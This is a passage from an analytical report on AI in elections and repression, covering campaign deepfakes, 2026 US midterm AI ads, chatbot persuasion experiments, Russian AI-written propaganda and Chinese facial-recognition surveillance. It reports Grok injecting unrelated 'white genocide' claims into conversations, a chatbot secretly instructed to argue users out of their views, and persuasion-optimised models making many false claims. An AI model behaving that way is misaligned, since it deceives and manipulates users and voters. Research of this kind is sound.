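### Newcomers in American Samoa and Japan

Jason Palmer's win over Joe Biden in American Samoa is perhaps the only case in which a challenger used AI heavily and beat a sitting president. Palmer never visited the territory before the vote, and he used AI to answer voters' questions by text and email. He also put about half a million dollars of his own money into his campaign, and he won nowhere else. The vote was 51 to 40, so Biden would have won if six Palmer voters had switched sides. In an electorate that small, a few conversations can decide the outcome,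 whether they are with a person or an AI.

Team Mirai, the Japanese party with the AI interviewer, has a longer record. Its founder, the engineer Takahiro Anno, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with an AI avatar that answered thousands of questions from voters. He came fifth with about 154,000 votes. The party won one seat in the upper house of parliament in 2025 and 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house in February 2026, so it now holds 12 seats.

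Team Mirai has grown a lot for a party that didn't exist before 2025. But all 11 of its lower-house seats came through proportional representation, which gives small parties seats they wouldn't win in single-member districts. The party also stood out in the 2026 campaign by opposing a cut in the consumption tax while its main rivals promised one. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party won a landslide in the same election. These results roughly match the contest model's prediction that when entry becomes easier, a new contender gets in but the strongest party still wins.

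### Ruling parties in Ghana and India

Before Ghana's election in December 2024, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, identified 171 fake accounts on X that appeared to use ChatGPT to write their posts. The accounts praised the ruling New Patriotic Party and its candidate, Vice President Mahamudu Bawumia, and called his opponent, John Mahama, a drunkard. Their support for the party doesn't prove that it ran them. Mahama won by about 57% to 42%.

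Ghana had defaulted on its foreign debt two years earlier, and inflation had gone above 50%. A ruling party would struggle to win after that, however many fake accounts supported it. The result therefore doesn't show whether the accounts gained it a few votes or none.

In December 2023, India's ruling party, the BJP, used AI to translate a Hindi speech by Prime Minister Narendra Modi live into Tamil, the main language of Tamil Nadu, where the party is weak. The BJP won no seats in Tamil Nadu in the 2024 general election. Its share of the vote there tripled to about 11%, but it also contested several times as many seats as in 2019, which alone would have raised its share. Across India, the BJP fell from 303 seats to 240 and needed allies to stay in office.

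In the same campaign, the DMK, which governed Tamil Nadu, used AI to recreate its former leader M. Karunanidhi, who had died in 2018. In one video he praised his son, the state's chief minister. The DMK and its allies won all 39 of the state's seats in the national parliament. Two years later, voters replaced the DMK state government with Joseph Vijay's new party, which makes it hard to credit AI with the earlier win.

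In other 2026 elections, too, the side known for its AI sometimes won and sometimes lost. Fidesz used AI on an exceptional scale in Hungary and lost power. In Bangladesh, Jamaat-e-Islami, whose supporters were early users of AI videos, lost heavily to the Bangladesh Nationalist Party. The BJP won West Bengal, where it was the challenger. These cases are not a random sample, since all of them made the news, but they count against the idea that the side known for its AI usually wins.

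### What creators in India and Taiwan's defenders reported

Interviews with the people who make AI content can help explain why campaigns use it as they do, which election results can't show. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. They spoke to "defenders" (fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who track manipulation) in both countries, and in India they also spoke to creators, including political consultants, influencers and advertisers.

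Defenders in both countries had expected realistic fakes that would deceive voters about what candidates had said or done, so they trained the public to spot them and built or bought detection tools. They saw few such fakes but many other uses of AI. Daepp and colleagues sort the AI portrayals of candidates by whether they flatter or attack and whether the use of AI is obvious.

| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
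|---|---|---|
| Flatters the candidate | "Soft fakes", such as Modi's likeness on a dancing rapper | "Auth fakes", such as a speech dubbed into another language with the candidate's approval |
| Attacks the candidate | "Deep roasts", such as two opposition leaders in a Bollywood scene about their failures | "Deepfakes", such as a speech altered to include controversial remarks |

Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious on purpose. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, made an image of a candidate more cartoonish so that nobody would mistake it for a photograph. He thought people who understood the message wouldn't care whether the picture was real. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who founded an AI start-up, added a visible watermark to his work after a deepfake of a Bollywood actress caused a national scandal.

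They were cautious mainly for legal and reputational reasons. An influencer who had been arrested said it had made him more careful about facts, and several start-up founders turned down "unethical" requests for fear of legal trouble. A creator with a known name could also lose future work over one dishonest video. Indian fact-checkers even saw voice cloning with one popular tool drop off when it introduced a fee of $1 a month. The fee was trivial, but paying it tied users to an identified account.

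Fear of prosecution is a different explanation for the shortage of deepfakes from Simon and Altay's, which relies more on limited attention and the difficulty of persuasion. If this fear restrains creators, its effect on power depends on who controls the police and prosecutors. It restrains both sides where prosecutors are independent, but where they answer to the ruling party, that party's creators have less to fear than the opposition's. Daepp and colleagues warn that tools for identifying users could also be used to suppress speech.

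Some uses of generative AI were harder to see. One Indian influencer described using ChatGPT to vary the wording of posts that paid workers published, because fact-checkers could recognise a paid campaign from identical posts. Creators also altered videos to suit the audience's caste and occupation. Small teams gain a lot from AI translation. Shrivastav, who comes from northern India, could work anywhere in the country because his local staff used ChatGPT to translate for him.

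But AI doesn't remove the cost of spreading content. Campaigns still hired influencers, paid "content farms" that build large audiences for sale, and sent messages to voters directly.

In Taiwan, defenders worried less about single lies than about floods of posts that drown out other topics. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, compared these floods to an attack that shuts down a website by sending it too many requests. Defenders used to recognise posts from mainland China by mistakes in converting its simplified characters into the traditional ones that Taiwan uses, but AI removed this clue. Foreign operators have little to fear from Taiwan's courts, and they can discard an account that has lost its reputation. The ruling party's candidate still won the presidency with about 40% of the vote, though his party lost its majority in parliament.

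The interviews are good evidence about motives, but they don't measure how common each use was or whether it worked. Daepp and colleagues didn't interview any creators in Taiwan, so their findings about creators' fears come from India. People who speak to researchers may also be more scrupulous than those who don't.

### The 2026 American midterms

The United States has the best running count of AI use in a single campaign. According to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, the Wesleyan Media Project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2024 cycle. By the midterms on 3 November 2026, the total was thousands of times higher.

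| Date of report | AI ads found | Spending on them | Republican share of ads | Share with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| 15 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 27% |
| 12 November | not given | $187 million | 90% | not given |

The November figures come from reporting by Poynter, a journalism institute. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) summarised that reporting after the vote. The 90% may really be a share of spending, since in September Republicans accounted for 80% of the ads but 83% of the money.

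Some of the growth comes from better searching. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project relied mostly on news reports and labelled ads, and noted that its coders had only just started checking for AI. By September, they were also looking for AI-made visuals. The falling share of labelled ads fits this change, because a search that starts with labels will find many labelled ads. But 20 of the first 33 ads had appeared since the start of April, so use was growing as well.

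Campaigns and groups had spent more than $10 billion on advertising by late October, according to the tracking firm AdImpact, cited in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026). Even $187 million is less than 2% of that total. The true share is higher, because nobody can count AI use that leaves no visible trace. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 83% of political professionals said they used AI for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. Their uses include refining scripts, recording voiceovers, analysing data and writing fundraising emails.

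This hidden use could also distort the measured gap between the parties. Many Republican ads put opponents next to figures such as Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Coders can spot a fake meeting much more easily than a cleaned-up background. If Democrats used AI more discreetly, the count would miss more of their ads. The gap is probably still real, because Republican consultants were also more likely than Democratic ones to report using AI every day.

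### Who paid for the ads

The Wesleyan totals break sponsors down only by party, so the Republican share can't be treated as the incumbents' share. A Republican ad would help an incumbent in Ohio, where Republican senator Jon Husted was defending his seat, but a challenger in Georgia, where Republicans were trying to unseat Democratic senator Jon Ossoff. A breakdown by incumbency should be possible, because the Wesleyan project works with OpenSecrets, which supplies information on candidates' status and on outside groups.

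Individual cases show how varied the sponsors were:

- A party committee. By April, the National Republican Senatorial Committee had made more than half a dozen AI ads against Democrats, according to Axios. One used a video game theme to attack the party's Senate candidates in Michigan, where the sitting senator was retiring.
- A candidate for a seat with no incumbent running. Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, rewriting the Book of Genesis to say that God was nonbinary. The ad used remarks that Talarico had made in the past, and an AI notice appeared 20 seconds in.
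- A challenger to a sitting governor. Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican in Massachusetts, imitated Governor Maura Healey's voice in a mock radio ad and showed her as the Grinch. Neither carried an explicit AI label, as NBC News' *AI-generated ads are trickling into political campaigns, sparking big worries* describes.
- The White House. Its staff posted AI-generated content that praised President Trump and mocked his critics. It can post to its own accounts for nothing, so content like this need not show up in any total of advertising spending.

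Outside groups paid for most Senate advertising of every kind, and the Texas race shows that a cheap ad achieves little without their money. AI may have helped Paxton produce a striking ad for very little, but donors changed the balance of advertising that Texans saw. From the Republican runoff in late May to early September, Talarico and his allies spent nearly $30 million on advertising, while groups supporting Paxton spent less than $3 million, according to Fortune (2026). Trump's political fund, which had recently held more than $400 million, then began spending on Paxton's behalf. Wesleyan Media Project found that only 27% of the $96 million spent on the race in the two weeks to 11 October favoured Talarico. Paxton's own campaign paid for less than $1 million of that total.

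### Incumbents who lost their primaries

Two well-known Republicans in Congress lost their party's nomination in May 2026, and AI ads appeared in both contests. In Texas, Paxton beat John Cornyn, a four-term senator backed by the party's Senate leaders. In Kentucky, Ed Gallrein beat Congressman Thomas Massie.

These victories are weak evidence that generative AI helps challengers, mainly because Trump, a far more powerful incumbent than those who lost, had endorsed both winners. In Kentucky, deepfakes also attacked both Massie and Gallrein, according to local reporting that PolitiFact lists among its sources. That primary attracted $33 million of spending, and outside groups paid for 77% of the advertising in about the last nine days before the vote.

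Counting how often candidates with AI ads won in November wouldn't show whether the ads worked. Groups put most of their money into races they expect to be close, so these candidates would win about half the time even if the ads did nothing. A fair test would compare similar races with and without the ads, or show the ads to randomly chosen voters, which is easier.

In a survey published in October by the foundation of the consultants' association, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. 84% said the same about cloning a candidate's own voice, though the survey didn't ask about candidates in prison. Sponsors kept buying such ads, which suggests that they expected little punishment.

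The more lasting effect of the 2026 campaign may come from data. Javaid (2026) reports in *Postmortem of AI ads* that the data AI companies collected during the campaign will help them target future ads at very specific audiences. First-time candidates could buy this service too, but the groups that spent the most in 2026 will most easily afford it.

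## Whether AI-written messages change votes

Election results can't show whether AI changed anyone's vote, but experiments can provide better evidence. Researchers randomly assign some people to talk to a chatbot that argues for a candidate or policy, then compare their views with those of people who didn't. These conversations change opinions more than most campaign messages do. It is much less clear how many voters would ever talk to such a chatbot, or which side could persuade them to do so.

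### The main experiments

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that averaged nine minutes. One of the most persuasive models, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved ratings almost 12 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In a follow-up on GPT-4o a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

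Chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. The disagreement matters because campaigns can deliver a written message much more easily than a conversation. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people in which AI-written messages shifted views, even on polarised policies such as a ban on assault weapons.

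It is harder to persuade people about candidates than about policies. In late summer 2024, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans rate their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris out of 100, then talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured one of them. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the average shift at two to three points and report that about a third of it lasted a month. People who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate moved almost four points, while existing supporters hardly moved, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Scientific American reported that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found larger effects among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

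*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), found that AI was more persuasive on ten British policy issues than elite competitive debaters, by 4.6 points, and professional canvassers, by 5.9. Its advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. This supports the staffing argument, since the canvassers cost £140 an hour and a small party can rent a model for pennies. But among people the team surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

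### What a few points mean

A four-point average shift on a 100-point scale can change few votes or none, depending on how individual ratings move, so it isn't equivalent to a swing of 4% of the vote. If 100 of Trump's opponents each raise their rating of him from 10 to 14, the average rises by four points and probably nobody changes their vote. The average rises by the same amount if four of them go from 0 to 100 and the other 96 don't move, but then four votes change.

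In the American experiment, one in 35 people who had said they wouldn't vote for Trump switched after talking with the pro-Trump chatbot, according to a news report excerpted in Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*. The pro-Harris chatbot won over one in 21. These figures come from survey answers, and some respondents may not have voted that way, or at all.

A shift in views can change more answers where opinions are weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had some American voters discuss a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, with a chatbot that openly argued against their position. Their views moved by about 12% of the scale. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued, presumably because many people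 were close to the middle.

### Which contenders could use it

A rich party would gain little by renting the biggest model. In the 2025 study, training a model with ten times as much computing power made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently.

Hackenburg and colleagues also raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about six points to nine, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. Llama then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive.

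The small model can run on a laptop, but the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o trained on data from tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. A small party would struggle to build this system from scratch. However, the team has published its code, and open-weight models have improved a lot since, so a shortage of persuasive software probably won't hold challengers back for long.

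Large parties' voter data may also matter less than many people expect. Giving the model information about the person made its arguments more persuasive by less than half a point on average, and never by more than one point. Simon and Altay count such data among the advantages of large parties, and it may still help them find the right voters.

None of these experiments directly tests whether AI helps little-known candidates more. The closest evidence comes from Massachusetts, where Lin's team tested chatbots on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. The effect reached double digits on the 100-point scale, compared with two or three points for Trump and Harris. Most voters had probably thought less about psychedelics than about Trump. In the 2026 study, AI's advantage over human persuaders was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

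This fits the finding that Twitter brought new donations to unknown politicians but not to experienced ones. However, if voters have no fixed opinion of a newcomer, the incumbent can also use a chatbot to shape that opinion.

### The cost in accuracy

The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, many of them wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that an AI set up for maximum persuasion would shift opinions by about 16 points and make 22 checkable claims per conversation. Of those claims, 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation in the study.

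The falsehoods don't seem to account for the persuasion, since telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. A party can therefore persuade people honestly, but it has to accept a less persuasive chatbot or pay someone to check the chatbot's claims.

This favours groups with no reputation to lose, such as an anonymous advertiser or a foreign propaganda site. It also makes watchdogs' work harder, because they can fact-check a television advertisement but may never see a private chat. Participants in the 2026 study could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so users may not catch false claims themselves.

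### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

DC Weekly, a website that belonged to a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from other sites with small edits. On about 20 September, they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media, slanting them against Ukraine and the Democrats. The model left parts of its instructions in the published text, which exposed the operators.

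In *Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the two periods using 22,889 articles. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch, and it covered a wider range of topics. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

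The researchers then showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch to AI. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims by about the same amount, and readers found the site equally credible. With AI, the operators published more articles without making each one less persuasive.

But the survey participants were paid to read the propaganda, whereas visitors to a propaganda site choose to read it. The operation's best-known success was an invented story that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. The AI-written articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper, while the audience came from other people's accounts.

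An opposition newspaper could increase its output in the same way. OpenAI could have cut off DC Weekly's operators if it had identified them. Such a cutoff is no longer much of an obstacle, since a Russian network called CopyCop has filled more than 300 fake news sites using its own uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3, according to the OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025).

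### From a conversation to votes

To get from an experiment to an election, multiply four things: the number of voters, the share who would hold a conversation, the share of those who would switch, and the share of switches that last until polling day. Consider a constituency of one million voters, with these assumptions:

- A party advertises its chatbot to all of them. In the Meta test by Chen and colleagues that offered people a dollar to chat, about 0.9% of those who saw the advertisement sent at least two messages. That makes 9,000 conversations.
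- Four in 100 of those people switch, which is between the rates for the pro-Trump and pro-Harris chatbots. This is generous, because it treats everyone who talks as an opponent.
- A third of the switches last the month until the vote.

The result is 9,000 × 0.04 × ⅓, or 120 votes. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Voters who talk | Lasting switches |
|---|---|---|
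| Nothing | 9,000 | 120 |
| The model is twice as persuasive | 9,000 | 240 |
| The chats happen just before the vote, so nothing fades | 9,000 | 360 |
| The party gets 10% of voters to talk | 100,000 | about 1,300 |
| Half of all voters talk to a chatbot that favours the party | 500,000 | about 6,700 |

Each switch between two candidates changes the margin by two votes, so even 120 switches could decide a very close race. Still, reaching 10% of voters instead of 0.9% helps far more than doubling the model's persuasiveness, and no model in these experiments was twice as persuasive as its nearest rivals. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same point about digital content in general.

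A party with a large following therefore has the most to gain from a persuasive chatbot, whether or not it is in office. In 2026, some American campaigns sought an audience by text message, using AI to ask voters for their views and sometimes to persuade them (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026).

It is uncertain whether chatbots win votes at a lower cost than ordinary advertising. Chen and colleagues estimated a cost of $48 to $74 per vote for chatbots and $100 for online video advertisements. They assumed that chatbots would work as well in a campaign as in an experiment, but that video advertisements would keep only 1% of their effect. That was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they asked, and the median guess was 14%. At the median, video advertisements would cost about $7 per vote, far less than chatbots.

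### The chatbots people already use

A good reply to this is that many voters already talk to chatbots, so nobody has to pay to get them to start. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes some Americans who asked AI to research their ballots for the 2026 midterms and even to help them decide how to vote.

So far, politics is a small part of what people ask AI. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic data cited by Velez and colleagues. The political share of conversations rose by about 20% in states with primaries in May, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*.

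A small share of conversations can still involve many voters. If someone has ten conversations a week and each has a 0.5% chance of being about the election, the chance that they have at least one about it over ten weeks is about 40%. The true share of users is probably lower, because politically engaged people ask more of these questions. Their minds are also harder to change.

A company could also have its chatbot bring up politics unprompted. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez and colleagues tested a subtler approach on 3,160 registered voters in three states, who used a chatbot built for the study. For eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of a basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

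The secret arguments moved support for the monthly payment by about one percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The group was also more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

If half of the million voters used a company's chatbot, a one-point effect would mean 5,000 more votes for a proposal, over 40 times what the party gained by advertising. But the margin of error on the one-point estimate includes zero, and the researchers chose an issue on which people should be easy to persuade. They expect smaller effects in a high-profile election. However, they gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade, so a determined company might have a larger effect.

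The company that runs a chatbot controls access to its audience, and that company may favour an incumbent, a challenger or neither. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides can use the best models, the companies that build them can give one side an advantage by deciding which positions the models will generate arguments for. Governments may also pressure those companies.

A chatbot can also affect an election without anyone intending it to. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to help stop Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of Nithya Raman, a city council member. One conversation doesn't show a pattern, but advice on stopping a candidate will tend to favour whichever rival looks strongest, often the incumbent.

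Some companies check their own models. Anthropic ran more than 600 test questions about the midterms to see whether Claude searched the web for current information. Even a small newsroom could afford the test that Velez and colleagues suggest, which is to ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and see whether its answers become more political.

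## Surveillance purchases and protest

Where elections can't remove a government, protest is often the main threat to it. If the reading argument is right, police who can watch more people will find organisers sooner and face fewer large protests. The best test of whether surveillance purchases work concerns facial recognition in China.

### What Chinese police bought after unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines data on 9,267 episodes of local political unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. The unrest data comes from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. The researchers matched the contracts to a list of 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies and found 28,023 contracts between these companies and police forces or other public security bodies. In one of them, from August 2018, a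 police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

"Unrest" here covers protests, demands (for a change of policy, for example) and threats (of a boycott, for example). Going by the paper's averages, only about a quarter of the episodes were protests.

Beraja and colleagues first checked whether unrest led police to buy facial recognition. They followed each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, from quarter to quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (about 18 episodes), purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.20 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it.

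However, a fast-growing city might have both more unrest and more money for software, so the researchers used the weather as a natural experiment. They took 18 measurements, such as rain, wind and visibility, and had an algorithm choose the combinations that best predicted unrest. One of the strongest predictors was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere in China. Unrest predicted by the weather is unlikely to reflect a city's growth or politics. Police responded to this unrest too, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

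Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new hires worked at desks instead of on patrol. These staffing changes suggest that police didn't buy the technology only to look modern.

### Whether the purchases reduced later unrest

Some weather normally leads to unrest, and Beraja and colleagues asked whether it had less effect where police already owned more facial recognition technology. Simply comparing unrest in places with more and less of the technology would give the wrong answer, because police buy it where they expect trouble.

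One standard deviation more facial recognition cut the number of extra episodes that such weather brought by about a quarter. Where police had also built up a large stock of cameras, the number fell by more than half. Cameras without facial recognition made no clear difference, which fits the reading argument, since police can do little with footage they can't search.

Facial recognition bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the result doesn't just reflect modern local government. Past unrest and local leaders' chances of promotion didn't explain it either. But the main estimate is only borderline significant by the usual statistical standard. Unlike the weather, the purchases weren't random, so police who bought more may also have, for example, recruited more informants, which the contracts wouldn't show.

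The result also covers only how much unrest increases when conditions favour it, so it doesn't show that facial recognition reduces protest overall. In average weather, places with one standard deviation more facial recognition had only about 0.15 fewer episodes of unrest per quarter, against an average of 2.4, and the weather design doesn't rule out other explanations for that difference. Places with large stocks of both facial recognition and cameras had more unrest in average weather, presumably because police had bought the equipment for places they were worried about.

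China censors its media, so news reports are an imperfect record of unrest there. If police who buy facial recognition also get better at keeping unrest out of the news, the data would show a fall in unrest that never happened. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that the results look similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

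Suppressing local unrest is also different from keeping a government in power. The researchers say they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their data end in 2020, two years before protests against Covid lockdowns spread across the country and some demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper. The government announced a sweeping relaxation of the rules on 7 December 2022. Economic strain also pushed it to relax them, but the protesters got much of what they wanted from a state with perhaps the most extensive surveillance in the world. Police later detained or put pressure on some of those who had taken part.

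*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) points out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising as surveillance has grown, citing the China Dissent Monitor, a Freedom House project that tracks protests and other public dissent. This doesn't contradict *AI-tocracy*, because unrest could have risen even faster without facial recognition, which can reduce local unrest even while opposition grows.

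### What the contracts did for the companies

Police contracts also helped the companies that won them. Beraja and colleagues studied firms whose first public security contract came from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, these firms produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. The likely reason is that a company working for the police can train its software on far more faces than it could collect itself.

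Firms with these contracts were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from another part of government in similarly troubled places. This is a large difference because very few Chinese facial recognition firms export. Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which unrest leads to purchases, which pay for better software, which makes the next protest easier to suppress. There is some evidence for each link, but they didn't follow the whole cycle in one place.

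### Exports

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same researchers (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) then collected 1,636 surveillance technology deals between 2008 and 2021, in which companies from 36 countries sold to buyers in 136 countries. China had the most export deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

Established democracies are large buyers too. Among the 100 biggest economies, they averaged 18 import deals each, while autocracies and weak democracies averaged between eight and nine. But autocracies and weak democracies buy more surveillance AI than their purchases of other advanced technology would predict, and they are especially likely to buy it from China. They are also more likely to buy it from China in years of domestic unrest, though their purchases of robots and other advanced products from China don't rise in those years. Established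 democracies show no such increase in surveillance AI purchases during unrest.

These purchases coincided with a wider decline in the buyers' political institutions. A government that is already cracking down would probably buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year, so the timing doesn't show that the technology caused the decline. The exports study also doesn't test whether the buyers had fewer protests afterwards. Its data come largely from company announcements, which may describe systems that never worked properly.

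Carrozza and colleagues think the technology may matter more to the buyers than to China. The Chinese state already had neighbourhood committees, local officials and informants to watch people, and it added digital tools to them over decades. A government without that network can now buy part of the system ready-made. If this is right, the Chinese estimates could understate the effect in countries where few people watched the population before. They could also overstate it, because software that identifies an organiser achieves little without local officers to act on the information.

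### What governments are doing with language models

Governments can use facial recognition to identify people in the street and language models to interpret what people write. The earlier calculation suggests that reading a country's messages has become cheap. Showing that this affects protest would require evidence that a government bought a system, that the system works, and that fewer people protested as a result.

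Most of the evidence from China is about use rather than purchases. *The Party's AI* (2025), by the Australian security policy think tank ASPI, describes how the Communist Party uses language models and other AI systems to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent in advance. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in another paper called *AI-tocracy*, analysed an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese company developed and sells. The news-sorting prompt on Baidu's unsecured server is direct evidence that a language model was in use. The accounts that OpenAI banned show only that people who appeared connected to the police wanted such tools. None of this work counts police contracts for language models the way Beraja and colleagues counted contracts for facial recognition.

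Even a system that clearly works may not use a language model. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) describes a WeChat user whose joke to a colleague about Xi Jinping and immortality was never delivered. A microphone had earlier picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and long life. WeChat evidently filters private chats within moments, but a list of banned words could have blocked this message.

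Law, an activist and former legislator from Hong Kong, reports that software does the first scan, but people still make the final decision in ambiguous cases. He is also unsure whether AI has made repression much cheaper. A Taiwanese research institute estimated that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan, or almost $200 billion, on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget. Reading messages can account for only part of that. Most of the cost of repression may be for police and officials, whom a language model doesn't replace, although police hiring fell after purchases of facial recognition, which suggests that some savings are possible.

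More information about contracts is public in the United States. The Lever reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, signed a $5.7 million contract in September 2025 for social media monitoring software from Zignal Labs. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to help review tens of thousands of foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas. Neither report shows how much of the work a language model does.

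A trial in July 2025 showed why a contract or an announcement is weak evidence of what a system does. It concerned the government's attempts to deport foreign students and academics over pro-Palestinian activism. A homeland security official testified that analysts had looked into about 5,000 people, and that most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website where activists list critics of Israel. That September, a federal judge ruled that the policy violated the right to free speech. The threat of deportation may well have kept some foreign students away from protests, but it could have done so without any AI.

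| | Purchase | System in use | Effect on unrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition, Chinese police | 28,023 contracts | Yes, and police changed their hiring | Weather that favours unrest has about a quarter less effect |
| Facial recognition and related exports | 1,636 deals | Not checked deal by deal | Not tested |
| Language models, China | No comparable count | Yes, for sorting news and censorship | Not measured |
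| Social media monitoring, US agencies | Contracts with known prices | Yes, but the role of language models is unclear | Not measured |

### The dictator's information problem

The main counter-argument is that repression spoils the information that AI needs. Rulers want to stop opponents from organising, but they also want to know what people really think, because hidden anger can turn a small incident into a revolt. People who fear punishment don't say what they think, which is why some autocracies run opinion polls that only officials may read.

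The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI could remove this weakness by letting a dictatorship process all its information in one place. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace disputed this in "Spirals of Delusion" (2022). Farrell (2023) summarises their reasons in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Officials whose careers depend on a number will falsify it, and a model trained on false numbers gives false results. All models also have biases, but in a democracy journalists, courts and opponents can point them out. In a dictatorship few people dare to, so the ruler acts on the errors, and the results of those actions go back into the data.

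Farrell admits that the article made a plausible case without testing it. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a similar idea, which he first called the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). He started with ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and obtained a model that a Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity. He then examined how well AI could identify posts to censor when trained on text written under different degrees of repression.

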